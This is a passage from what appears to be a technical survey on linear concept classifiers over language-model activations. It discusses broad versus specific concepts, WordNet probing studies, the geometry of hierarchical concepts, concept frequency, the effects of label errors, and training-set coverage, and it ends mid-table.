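Positive examples of a broad concept are much easier to find, because every text about a descendant of the concept counts. Pretraining data also usually contains far more text about broad concepts, so the language model's activations may represent *animal* more reliably than a rare breed of dog.

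Specific concepts also have more similar siblings in the ontology. Descriptions of animals and plants differ in almost every detail, but poodles and beagles eat the same food, go on the same walks and see the same vets, so a text may contain very little besides the breed name to distinguish them.

Some evidence suggests that broad distinctions are more prominent in activations than fine ones. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* clusters the activations for 36,308 examples without using labels, then checks how well the clusters match lists of 28, 7 and 4 emotion categories. The match with the two shorter lists gets close to its best level with substantially fewer clusters than the match with the list of 28. A linear classifier can still read the finer distinctions.

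*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* studies the balance between tightness and closeness more formally. It takes a theory that Sorscher and colleagues developed for vision in 2022 and applies it to activations from Llama-3-8B. The theory uses the geometry of the categories' clouds of activations, including how far apart two clouds are and how widely each one spreads, to predict how well a classifier will do after training on a few examples.

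### How the negatives can reverse the ranking

A simplified version of that idea shows why there may be no single answer to whether broad or specific concepts are easier. Suppose that the scores of the positives and the negatives form two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, that their averages are a distance Δ apart, and that the threshold is halfway between them. The expected accuracy on a balanced test is then

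accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Varied members increase σ, while close negatives reduce Δ. With invented numbers for *animal* and *poodle*:

| Classifier | Negatives | Δ | σ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | random texts | 5 | 2 | 89% |
| poodle | random texts | 5 | 1 | 99% |
| animal | texts about plants | 4 | 2 | 84% |
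| poodle | texts about beagles | 1.5 | 1 | 77% |

Whether *poodle* or *animal* is easier to classify depends on the negative examples. *Poodle* is easier to distinguish from random texts because poodles are more alike than animals are, while *animal* is easier to distinguish from its sibling concepts because plants are further from animals than beagles are from poodles.

This argument is based on assumptions that none of the experiments below tests. A direct test would train each classifier twice with the same number of examples, once against random texts and once against texts about sibling concepts, and plot both accuracies against specificity. Concepts at different levels would need to be similarly frequent. Otherwise, accuracy could fall just because the model represents rare concepts less well.

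An ontology also makes it easy to change the difficulty of the negatives by accident. If a program always draws negatives from a concept's siblings, the negatives become more similar to the positives further down the hierarchy, so a fall in accuracy with depth would be partly due to the sampling rule. If the program always draws negatives from unrelated branches, the classifiers for specific concepts are never tested on the hardest comparisons.

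### A test on WordNet with older models

*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* is the most extensive comparison of WordNet concepts by specificity. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto tested nine kinds of model, all now several generations old. These ranged from Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a fixed vector, to BERT, GPT-2 and T5.

The task was to decide whether one concept is an ancestor of another. For each example, the group took a concept such as *poodle*, one of its ancestors, such as *dog*, and a third concept from an unrelated part of WordNet. Of the six ordered pairs these concepts form, only the one that makes *dog* an ancestor of *poodle* is correct. During training, the group gave the correct pair five times the weight of each wrong one. For models that use context, they took each concept's activation from a WordNet gloss that mentions it.

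The researchers split the concepts into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, with no concept in more than one. They also balanced how often each concept appeared as the broader and the narrower member of a pair, so learning which terms are typically broader didn't help. When they replaced the models' vectors with random ones, accuracy was about 50%.

With real vectors, F1 ranged from 0.77 for Word2Vec to 0.84 for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. These scores are only 0.10 to 0.17 above the F1 of 0.67 that a classifier would get on balanced data by calling every pair correct.

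For most models, F1 fell as concepts got more specific, as measured by relative depth (0% at the root, 100% at the bottom). F1 rose with the number of subclasses. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that broad concepts appear more often and in more varied contexts, partly through their subclasses, so that a text about a chihuahua also teaches the model about animals. They also used the models' classifiers to rebuild part of WordNet from 46 unseen concepts. The reconstructions captured the main categories but got many fine relations wrong.

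The test behind these results differs from *dog* detection. Its classifier was a nonlinear network with 384 hidden units, because linear methods had failed. It also took two concepts as input, whereas a *dog* classifier only has to decide whether one text involves a dog.

The design may also have made specific concepts look harder than they are. Pairs that were further apart in WordNet were considerably harder, so (chihuahua, dog) was easier than (chihuahua, entity). A specific concept has more ancestors, so it can be paired with more distant ones. In the small hierarchy, *animal* has only *organism* above it, one link away, while the three ancestors of *poodle* are two links away on average. If the program picks ancestors at random, some of the fall in F1 with depth could come from these longer distances.

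The results also varied greatly between categories. These are the average F1 scores of the concepts in several of them:

| Category | Word2Vec | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social group | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Artifact | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Attribute | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Matter | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Person | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Taxonomic group | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Genus | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

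Concreteness doesn't explain the order, since BERT did better on social groups and attributes than on matter. Taxonomic groups, which include genera, were hard for every model. The researchers read some of the glosses and suspected that the context was confusing, because another concept would often fit the same sentence equally well. In WordNet, a genus such as *Canis* usually has no subclasses, because dogs and wolves are members of the genus rather than kinds of genus. Genera would therefore count as highly specific concepts, and they may account for part of the apparent effect of specificity.

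The number of siblings made almost no difference for the models that use context. But the test couldn't detect whether close siblings make specific concepts harder to classify, because the third concept always came from an unrelated part of WordNet. The classifier never had to distinguish between siblings such as poodle and beagle.

### A linear map for each level

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found much more linear structure in newer models. They built on Chanin and colleagues' method, which finds a concept's direction by reversing a linear map, and fitted a separate map for each level of a hierarchy, such as one from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. They trained each map on eight examples.

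They tested four models on five hierarchies. Locations ran from cities to continents, and the others covered people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They divided each hierarchy near the top, so a map trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania had to work on Asia and Africa. To classify a child such as Osaka, they chose the parent whose direction gave the highest score. The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels, were:

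| Hierarchy | Averaged activations | Support vector machine | Linear map per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The linear maps beat both alternatives in every hierarchy, and also in the other three models. The support vector machine had one advantage in the comparison, because its training set included some of the test data. It needed this data because a support vector machine can't predict a parent that is missing from its training data.

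The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 in a Llama 3.1 8B activation. The directions also affected the model's output. When the group subtracted one parent's direction from the activation and added another's, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the hierarchy.

The averages in the table pool all the levels, so they can't show whether specific concepts are harder to classify. A comparison between levels has to allow for chance, because a random guess is right 20% of the time among five continents but 0.6% of the time among 168 countries. Sakata and colleagues correct for this when they break their results down by depth.

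The paper's examples include errors at both specific and broad levels. The method placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but correctly put it in Eastern Asia, as one would expect if broad distinctions are easier. The reverse happened with a dolphin, which the method correctly identified as a cetacean but classified at the next, broader level as a fish instead of a mammal.

The group also removed facts that the model didn't know. They gave each model a multiple-choice question about every child and kept only the children whose parent it identified correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this kept 90% of the lowest-level locations but only 44% of the lowest-level research topics. It kept 84% of the lowest-level organisms and 55% of those one level up. The filter makes sense for studying how a model represents what it knows, but if models know less about rare, specific concepts, it removes the cases in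 which a classifier would be most likely to fail.

Like Chanin and colleagues' method, this one picks the best of several answers instead of answering yes or no. Adding 2 to every parent's score for an input doesn't change which parent is picked, but adding 2 to a *dog* classifier's scores for all texts in a certain style could produce many false positives. The accuracies in the table therefore don't apply to separate yes-or-no classifiers for the same concepts.

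Small changes in the set-up affected accuracy considerably. The accuracy of Qwen3 14B on people rose from 0.82 to 0.98 when the prompt had it complete sentences of the form "X is a" instead of choosing from a list. This increase is larger than the difference between many pairs of models.

### The geometry of broad and specific concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how the directions for broad and specific concepts relate. Earlier work had mostly studied pairs of opposites such as male and female, where the concept is a direction from one to the other. A concept like *animal* has no natural opposite, so Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to concepts that are either present or absent.

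They argue that a specific concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to the parent's. For example, if the vector for *animal* is (2, 0) and the vector for *dog* is (2, 1), the refinement is (0, 1). Moving an activation along the refinement would make the model more likely to write about a dog rather than another animal, without changing how likely it is to write about an animal. In the earlier toy case, the classifier trained only against the wolf story found a direction of this kind.

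Park and colleagues tested the idea on the WordNet hierarchy with Gemma-2B. They compared the distances between concepts in WordNet with the cosine similarities of their vectors, and repeated the comparison with shuffled vectors as a control. They used the fixed vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens, so the test leaves out context and, as Sakata and colleagues point out, concepts with names longer than one token, such as *baseball player*.

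*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these findings are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so near-perfect right angles are expected by chance.

When one concept contains another, the vector for the broader concept can be at right angles to the difference between the two concepts' vectors. Suppose there are four animal words, two of which are dogs, and their vectors are unrelated: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The average for animals is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average for dogs is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting the animal average from the dog average gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the animal average. Park and colleagues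 use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but the example shows that a right angle doesn't require the model to have learned anything about dogs.

The critique makes the same point about a second finding, that the vectors of sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in another number of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the vectors of categories made of random words form a simplex too. It also finds this geometry in untrained vectors after whitening, a transformation that makes them vary equally in every direction.

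This makes the geometry weaker evidence that models organise concepts into a hierarchy. It matters much less for concept classifiers, which are tested on new examples. A classifier that correctly identifies dogs in texts outside its training data works regardless of the angle between its direction and the one for *animal*.

Nava and Wyart propose an explanation that makes a more specific prediction. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. From this, they prove that the directions along which word vectors vary most should separate broad branches first and narrower ones later.

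The curve f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d) was fitted to how strongly words d links apart tend to occur together, for a group of organism words. In a tree with plants and animals, two kinds of plant (flowers and trees) and two kinds of animal (birds and fish), the direction that separates birds from fish has strength f(0) − f(2) = 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The same calculation for plants against animals gives 2.71, because the three words on each side reinforce one another.

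The predicted order appeared in Word2Vec vectors across many parts of WordNet, and to a large extent in the next-token vectors of Gemma 2B. Chance alone would not produce this order, because random vectors would not consistently separate plants from animals before separating birds from fish.

If activations have the same order as word vectors, some common training choices would favour broad concepts. Principal component analysis, which Palit and colleagues use, would discard the difference between a poodle and a beagle before the difference between a plant and an animal. A strong penalty on the weights would have a similar effect, because it most restricts the use of directions with little variance. Nava and Wyart did not study activations in context, so this would need testing, for example by comparing *animal* and *poodle* classifiers before and after principal component analysis.

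A linear classifier can still be accurate when the direction is weak. If poodles and beagles differ only slightly along some direction, but hardly anything else affects activations along it, a classifier with enough examples can separate them almost perfectly.

### How often the model has met the concept

Specific concepts also tend to be rarer in text, and rarity may matter more than position in the hierarchy. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models' recall of ontology entries depends on how often the entries appear on the web. The models were given a concept's name and asked for its identifier. For *kidney development* in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, the correct answer is GO:0001822. The number can't be worked out from the name, so a model has to have memorised it.

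GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, gave the correct identifier for 37% of the entries in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, and 13% of those in the Gene Ontology. Its accuracy was about 1% on Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, and on a sample from the general database Wikidata. The other models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia-12B. All four are old, and newer models may recall more.

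The researchers then searched the web for pages containing both the name and the identifier, and sorted the entries in ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology into 50 groups by the number of search results. Accuracy rose steadily with this number. The rank correlation between them, where 1 would mean identical order, was between 0.69 and 0.99 for every model and both ontologies. These correlations are for group averages, so they are weak evidence of how well frequency predicts accuracy on a single entry.

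The type of error also depended on how common the entry was. When a model gave the wrong Gene Ontology identifier, it often belonged to a concept with a similar name, such as *heart trabecula morphogenesis* instead of *heart valve morphogenesis*. This happened more for common entries than for rare ones.

Results on identifiers are only indirect evidence about concept classifiers, because a language model can know what a poodle is without knowing its number in a database. A model also has to memorise identifiers exactly, whereas a text often supplies information about an unfamiliar concept. If a sentence says that a rare breed barked and fetched a stick, the activations may well represent *dog* even if the model has never processed the breed's name, but they would give a classifier for the breed itself much less information.

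Frequency doesn't follow specificity exactly either. In the invented corpus above, as in ordinary English, the word "dog" is more common than both "organism" and "poodle". Counting mentions of narrower concepts such as *dog* makes *organism* the most frequent concept, but most of those mentions never use the word "organism". Whether they help the model represent *organism* depends on whether the model connects a text about a dog with the broader concept.

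Aspillaga and colleagues attribute the better scores of broad concepts partly to frequency, but in their test F1 fell for the most frequent words. It fell more for GPT-2, T5 and the fixed word vectors than for BERT and related models.

A researcher can partly separate the effects of specificity and frequency by comparing concepts of similar frequency at different depths, such as a common breed of dog and an uncommon word for a broad class of animals. The researcher could also use Sakata and colleagues' multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge of each concept. At each level, the classifier's accuracy would then be reported separately for concepts the model gets right and concepts it gets wrong, instead of discarding the latter.

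## How wrong labels affect training and measured accuracy

Comparing broad and specific concepts is fair only if their labels are equally reliable. A label error is an example whose label doesn't match the definition of the concept, such as a text about a cat among the positives for *dog*. Label errors in the training set can change a classifier's weights and threshold. In the test set, they change the reported score, even if the classifier is accurate.

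### Random, one-sided and systematic errors

An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key makes random errors, which are equally likely for any text. An annotator who answers "no dog" whenever time runs out makes one-sided errors, which put texts about dogs among the negatives but never put other texts among the positives. A labelling model that marks every text that mentions a pet as "dog" makes systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the text.

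Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, describe random and one-sided errors with two numbers. A is the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, and B is the share of labelled negatives that are really positives. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise typical of their true class, the average activation of each labelled group is a mixture of the true averages:

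labelled positives: (1 − A)μ₊ + Aμ₋

labelled negatives: Bμ₊ + (1 − B)μ₋

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − A − B)(μ₊ − μ₋), so the difference of means gets shorter but keeps its direction.

The midpoint threshold does move if A and B differ. In the earlier example of the difference of means, the positives had an average score of 6.5, the negatives 1.5, and the threshold was 4. Suppose there are many more examples and the averages for true positives and true negatives stay the same, but 30% of the labelled negatives are really positives. The average score of the labelled negatives rises to 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 3, and the threshold rises to 4.75. The new point (2, 0.5), which scores 4.5, changes from "present" to "absent". Negatives mislabelled as positives lower the threshold and cause false alarms.

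Something similar happens in logistic regression. If a labeller misses 30% of dog texts, a text with a 60% chance of being about a dog has only a 42% chance of a positive label. A classifier that fits these labels well will output 0.42, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a miss. According to Menon and colleagues, the threshold that minimises errors on the true labels is

(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2

where ρ₊ is the share of true positives with a negative label and ρ₋ is the share of true negatives with a positive label. Here it is 0.35. The order of the texts doesn't change, because a higher chance of being about a dog still means a higher chance of a positive label.

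If ρ₊ and ρ₋ are equal, the best threshold stays at 0.5, but the classifier's outputs move towards 0.5. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, no text has more than an 80% chance of a positive label. A researcher who sets a threshold of 0.9 to avoid false alarms would then get almost no detections from a well-fitted classifier.

Systematic errors change the direction as well. In this toy case, the first number in the activation is high for dogs and the second is high for pets, and there are equally many texts of each kind:

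| Text | Activation | Correct label | Label from the model | Score with correct labels: h₁ − 0.5 | Score with the model's labels: h₁ + h₂ − 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | (1, 1) | dog | dog | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Stray dog | (1, 0) | dog | dog | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Pet cat | (0, 1) | no dog | dog | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Tax form | (0, 0) | no dog | no dog | −0.5 | −0.67 |

Both classifiers use the difference of means, up to a scaling factor, as the direction and the midpoint as the threshold. The labelling model mislabels a quarter of the texts, and the classifier trained on its labels flags pet cats. The same number of random errors would have left the direction at (1, 0). More training data doesn't help with systematic errors, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

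### Errors at different levels of the hierarchy

If each label also applies to the concept's ancestors, a text about a beagle mislabelled *poodle* has the wrong labels for *poodle* and *beagle* but the correct ones for *dog*, *animal* and *organism*. Confusion between siblings therefore causes label errors for the siblings but not for the ancestors they share.

False positive labels also affect specific concepts more, because those concepts are rarer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts are about poodles and 5,000 are about animals. For each concept, a labeller correctly marks all the true cases but also wrongly marks 1% of the other texts. For *animal*, this adds 50 wrong labels to 5,000 correct ones, so A is about 0.01. For *poodle*, it adds 99 wrong labels to 100 correct ones, so A is about 0.50, meaning that about half the positive training examples are wrong.

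### The effect on the measured score

Now suppose that the training labels are correct but a share r of the test labels are wrong. Take a balanced test set and a classifier with true accuracy a. If the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, the classifier agrees with the label in two cases: when both are right, and when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

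If a classifier's true accuracy is a = 0.95 and a fraction r = 0.10 of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect classifier would get 0.90 on the same test.

For AUROC, the calculation uses pairs of one labelled positive and one labelled negative. With A = 0.10 and B = 0.05, and a classifier whose true AUROC is 0.95, there are three kinds of pair:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
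|---|---|---|
| Both labels correct | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.95 |
| Both labels wrong | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.05 |
| One label wrong, so both texts belong to the same class | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The weighted average is about 0.88. Menon and colleagues give the general result:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − A − B)(true AUROC − 0.5)

This applies to every classifier on the same test, so random label errors don't change which one is best on average. They make differences harder to detect, because the gap between two classifiers shrinks by the same factor while the sampling error stays about the same size. In the poodle example, where A is about 0.50, a true AUROC of 0.95 would become 0.73, while for *animal* it would stay at about 0.95. A plot of these scores against specificity would show a large drop caused entirely by the label errors.

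Both formulas assume that, within each true class, the wrong labels fall on texts at random with respect to the classifier's scores. This is unlikely if the same labelling model labels the training and test sets, because the classifier can learn its mistakes. Let e be the classifier's true error rate and c the share of texts on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. The measured accuracy is then 1 − e − r + 2c. With r = 0.10:

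| Classifier | True accuracy | Both wrong (c) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the labels | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| All its errors fall on mislabelled texts | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Reproduces every label error | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The classifier in the last row is the worst of the three but has the best score. A researcher who uses the same labels to choose a layer or a penalty will favour settings that reproduce the labeller's mistakes. This is a risk for any dataset labelled entirely by one model, including the data for Abdelwahab and colleagues' four concepts.

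### Random errors on image features

Random label errors don't change the expected direction, but they can still do a lot of harm when the training set is small relative to the number of dimensions. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. They took the final features of three image networks for 5,000 training images, replaced 20% or 40% of the labels with a random wrong class, and fitted logistic regression with a default penalty. They kept the correct labels for the 10,000 test images.

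With the 1,280 features of EfficientNet-B0, accuracy fell from 88.8% with correct labels to 68.3% with 20% of labels wrong and 49.0% with 40% wrong. Using principal component analysis to reduce the features to about 60 dimensions before training raised accuracy with 40% of labels wrong to 85.0%. With correct labels, reducing the dimensions gave no real benefit.

The features contain far more dimensions than it takes to separate the classes. In all three networks, the first 40 dimensions held at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages. The rest added little information about the classes but gave the classifier more ways to fit wrong labels. For ResNet-18 with 40% of labels wrong, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21.7 points with all 512 dimensions and 4.1 points with 40. Projecting onto random directions gave roughly 40–75% of the gain from principal components,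 so much of the benefit comes from having fewer dimensions.

The 85.0% is slightly flattering, because Wang and Zhang chose the number of dimensions by its test accuracy. In a fairer comparison, they trained on 4,000 images and used another 1,000 with correct labels to choose either the number of dimensions or the strength of the penalty:

| Network | Wrong labels | All dimensions, default penalty | Fewer dimensions, default penalty | All dimensions, tuned penalty |
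|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1% | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

Tuning the penalty worked best in every row. This fits the earlier result that a strong penalty turns the weights towards the difference of means. On average, random label errors don't change the direction of that difference.

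The figures don't apply directly to yes-or-no classifiers, because the same error rate does more damage with two classes than with ten. When 40% of labels are wrong, the correct label has a share of 60% in both cases, but each wrong label has only about 4% with ten classes, compared with 40% with two. Language models also have longer activations. With the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3-8B activation, a linear classifier can fit 5,000 random labels perfectly, so the penalty probably matters even more there.

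Discarding dimensions helped much less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes. Keeping all dimensions worked best when 20% of the labels were wrong, and discarding some improved accuracy by only 1.7 points when 40% were wrong. This is consistent with principal component analysis discarding fine distinctions between concepts, but having only about 50 training images per class may also have contributed.

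### Errors between similar options

Real labellers are more likely to confuse a poodle with a beagle than with a tax form. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared such errors with random ones on synthetic messages, for example customer questions that a model has to sort by topic. They used 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages. To create confusable errors, they swapped the correct option for the wrong one that models trained on the original labels found most plausible, so a question about logging in might become a question about passwords. They trained a linear classifier on word and character counts and fine-tuned a language model on the same labels:

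| Errors in the training labels | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 10% random | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 20% random | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| 40% random | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| 20% confusable | 75.8% | 79.4% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, confusable errors lowered the linear classifier's score by about 10 points and random errors by about 7. At 40%, confusable errors lowered it by 35 points. Neither the linear classifier nor the fine-tuned model is a classifier on fixed activations, and each fine-tuned result with added errors comes from a single run. Khan and Misri note that the confusable errors differ from the random ones in being both plausible and consistent. They also note that they chose the swaps using the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage.

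Confusable errors also seem to be common in practice. An independent language model disagreed with 3.5% of the original test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the option that Khan and Misri's procedure would have swapped in. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that BERT withstands artificial label errors but does much worse with realistic ones that depend on the text.

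The disputed labels also give some evidence on whether classifier errors and label errors are independent. The fine-tuned model's predictions differed from 39.9% of the disputed labels but only 12.2% of the others. In some of these cases, the prediction may be right and the label wrong. But the predictions matched about 60% of the disputed labels, and wherever those labels are wrong, the predictions are wrong too.

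### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied label errors alongside other problems with training data. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, which cover topics such as whether a phrase occurs in a text, whether a historical figure was a politician, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B under four difficult conditions:

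| Condition | What varied | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Standard |
| Imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of the training examples | The same share of positives |
| Label errors | 0% to 50% of the training labels flipped | Original labels |
| Shifted data | Another language, altered names or cartoon characters, among other changes, in 8 datasets | 300 changed examples |

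The group tested whether features from sparse autoencoders improve classifiers, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less room to fit wrong labels. They compared such classifiers with logistic regression on the activations and, for scarce and imbalanced data, with four other standard methods. On average, the sparse autoencoder features gave no meaningful improvement under any condition. Logistic regression was most often the best method when data were plentiful and balanced.

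Logistic regression generally did better than the sparse autoencoder on shifted data. One autoencoder feature detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in the French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and Engels had reported the opposite result for label errors in a preliminary post on LessWrong. With 1,024 training examples and 30% of the labels flipped, the autoencoder classifiers seemed to win on 40% or more of the datasets. They explain in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that some apparent wins on very noisy datasets disappeared when they chose the method by its validation score instead of its test score. The interpretability company Goodfire still reports an advantage under label noise for a personal-information detector it built for the retailer Rakuten.

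Wrong validation labels make it difficult to choose a method. For this reason, Kantamneni and colleagues didn't use validation scores to choose one in the label-error condition and compared just two fixed methods. By the AUROC formula, random label flips shouldn't change which method is best on average, but they shrink the differences between methods. At 40% flips, a true AUROC gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.01, which is too small to detect with the roughly 200 validation texts the researchers would have had.

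The group also found apparent errors in CoLA, a widely used dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation did not match the label looked mislabelled. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. The group found similar errors using logistic regression trained on CoLA's own labels.

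Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check with linguistics students, the figure was 13%. The models' figure may be higher partly because their prompt also required correct punctuation, and the post says the results were sensitive to the prompt.

Logistic regression, the single feature and the CoLA labels all had about the same overall accuracy when measured against the majority vote. On the disputed sentences alone, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. Logistic regression had apparently learned some of the errors in its training labels.

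### Remedies and their limits

Checking every label takes a long time, so researchers often start with the examples where a classifier gives high probability to a different label, as in the CoLA case. The classifier should not have been trained on the examples it is used to check, or it may have memorised their labels. This method is good at finding random errors, but it would find none of the errors in the toy case with pets, because the classifier predicts the labelling model's label for every pet cat.

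The method can also bias a test set. If a researcher checks only the test examples on which the classifier and the label disagree, each correction raises the measured accuracy, but the errors they share remain. The bias is small for the classifier with 95% accuracy and independent errors, whose score would rise from 86% to 95.5%. The classifier that reproduces every label error would keep its score of 100%.

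A second annotator helps if the two make different mistakes. Two annotators who each mislabel 10% of texts independently will disagree on 18% of them. Among the texts on which they agree, only about 1.2% of the labels are wrong. But if both count every pet as a dog, they will agree on the wrong label for a cat. Khan and Misri note that a second pass can't remove errors common to both passes. Their messages had already passed such a check, in which a language model chose an option without being given the intended answer. A labelling model from another family, or a person with a written definition, is less likely to make the same mistakes. Discarding the texts on which annotators disagree also makes the test easier, because these tend to be the borderline cases.

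A stronger penalty or fewer dimensions can limit the damage from random errors without relabelling, but Wang and Zhang's best settings depended on 1,000 correctly labelled validation images. These methods also do little about systematic errors, which often follow a prominent feature such as *pet*. As the penalty grows, the classifier's direction approaches the difference of means, which was still wrong in the toy case.

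The most dependable way to measure accuracy when some labels are wrong is to use a small audited test set. The researcher draws texts at random, and people label them from the concept's written definition without seeing the original labels or the classifier's outputs. If the classifier is right on 190 of 200 audited texts, its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%.

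One could instead use the audit to estimate r and then correct the score on a larger unaudited test set by solving the accuracy formula for a:

a = (measured accuracy − r)/(1 − 2r)

The correction is of limited use because r is estimated from only 200 original labels. If 20 of them turn out to be wrong, r is 10%, but its confidence interval runs from about 7% to 15%. For a measured accuracy of 86%, the corrected value could then be anything from about 92% to more than 100%. The correction also assumes that errors are independent, whereas the direct measurement doesn't.

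Auditing 200 texts for each of the 7,269 concepts on HatCat's list would take about 1.5 million labels. Auditing a random sample of concepts at each level is more practical. For example, auditing all 5 concepts at the top level and 20 at each of the other four would take 17,000 labels. This would show whether label quality differs between broad and specific concepts, but it wouldn't identify the badly labelled concepts outside the sample.

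## How many examples are needed, and how varied they must be

A classifier trained on correct labels can still be inaccurate if the training set is too small or leaves out part of the concept. Adding more texts of the same kind can reduce the error from a small sample, but it doesn't improve coverage, which is how many of the concept's subtypes and contexts the training examples include.

### Error from a small sample

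Two researchers who collect different texts about dogs will get slightly different weights. For the difference of means, a standard formula gives the size of this variation. If each number in the activation has variance σ² within each class, and there are n positives and N negatives, the variance of each weight is

σ²/n + σ²/N

| Positives | Negatives | Variance of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.200σ² |
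| 10 | 1,750 | 0.101σ² |
| 20 | 20 | 0.100σ² |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.002σ² |

With only 10 positives, adding 1,740 negatives helps about as much as adding 10 examples of each class. More negatives can't bring the variance below 0.1σ², because the average of the positives still comes from 10 texts.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved a related result for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. When the positives are fixed and the number of random negatives, N, grows, the variance due to the choice of negatives falls roughly as 1/N. This setup is realistic because labelled examples of a concept are hard to collect, while random examples are easy to get. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data agree with the result.

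As the number of negative examples grows, the classifier's weights converge to a fixed direction, but that direction depends on the positive examples. If all the positives for *dog* are about poodles, adding negatives only makes the classifier detect poodles more consistently.

### An *animal* classifier trained on mammals

Suppose that a researcher wants an *animal* classifier but collects positives only about mammals. In a toy case with two numbers per activation, texts about mammals average (3, 1), texts about insects average (0, 4), and texts without animals average (0, 0). The difference of means gives the weights (3, 1) and a midpoint threshold of 5. The average mammal text scores 10 and the average insect text scores 4. If the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.9, the classifier detects 90% of the mammal texts and 40% of the insect texts. On an even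 mix of the two, its recall is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

A million more mammal texts would only bring the estimated weights closer to (3, 1), and those are the weights that miss most of the insects. Even perfect recall on mammals would raise the figure for the mix to just 70% if recall on insects stayed at 40%. Replacing half of the mammal texts with insect texts does much more, without any increase in the number of examples:

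| Positives | Weights | Threshold | Recall on mammals | Recall on insects | Recall on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
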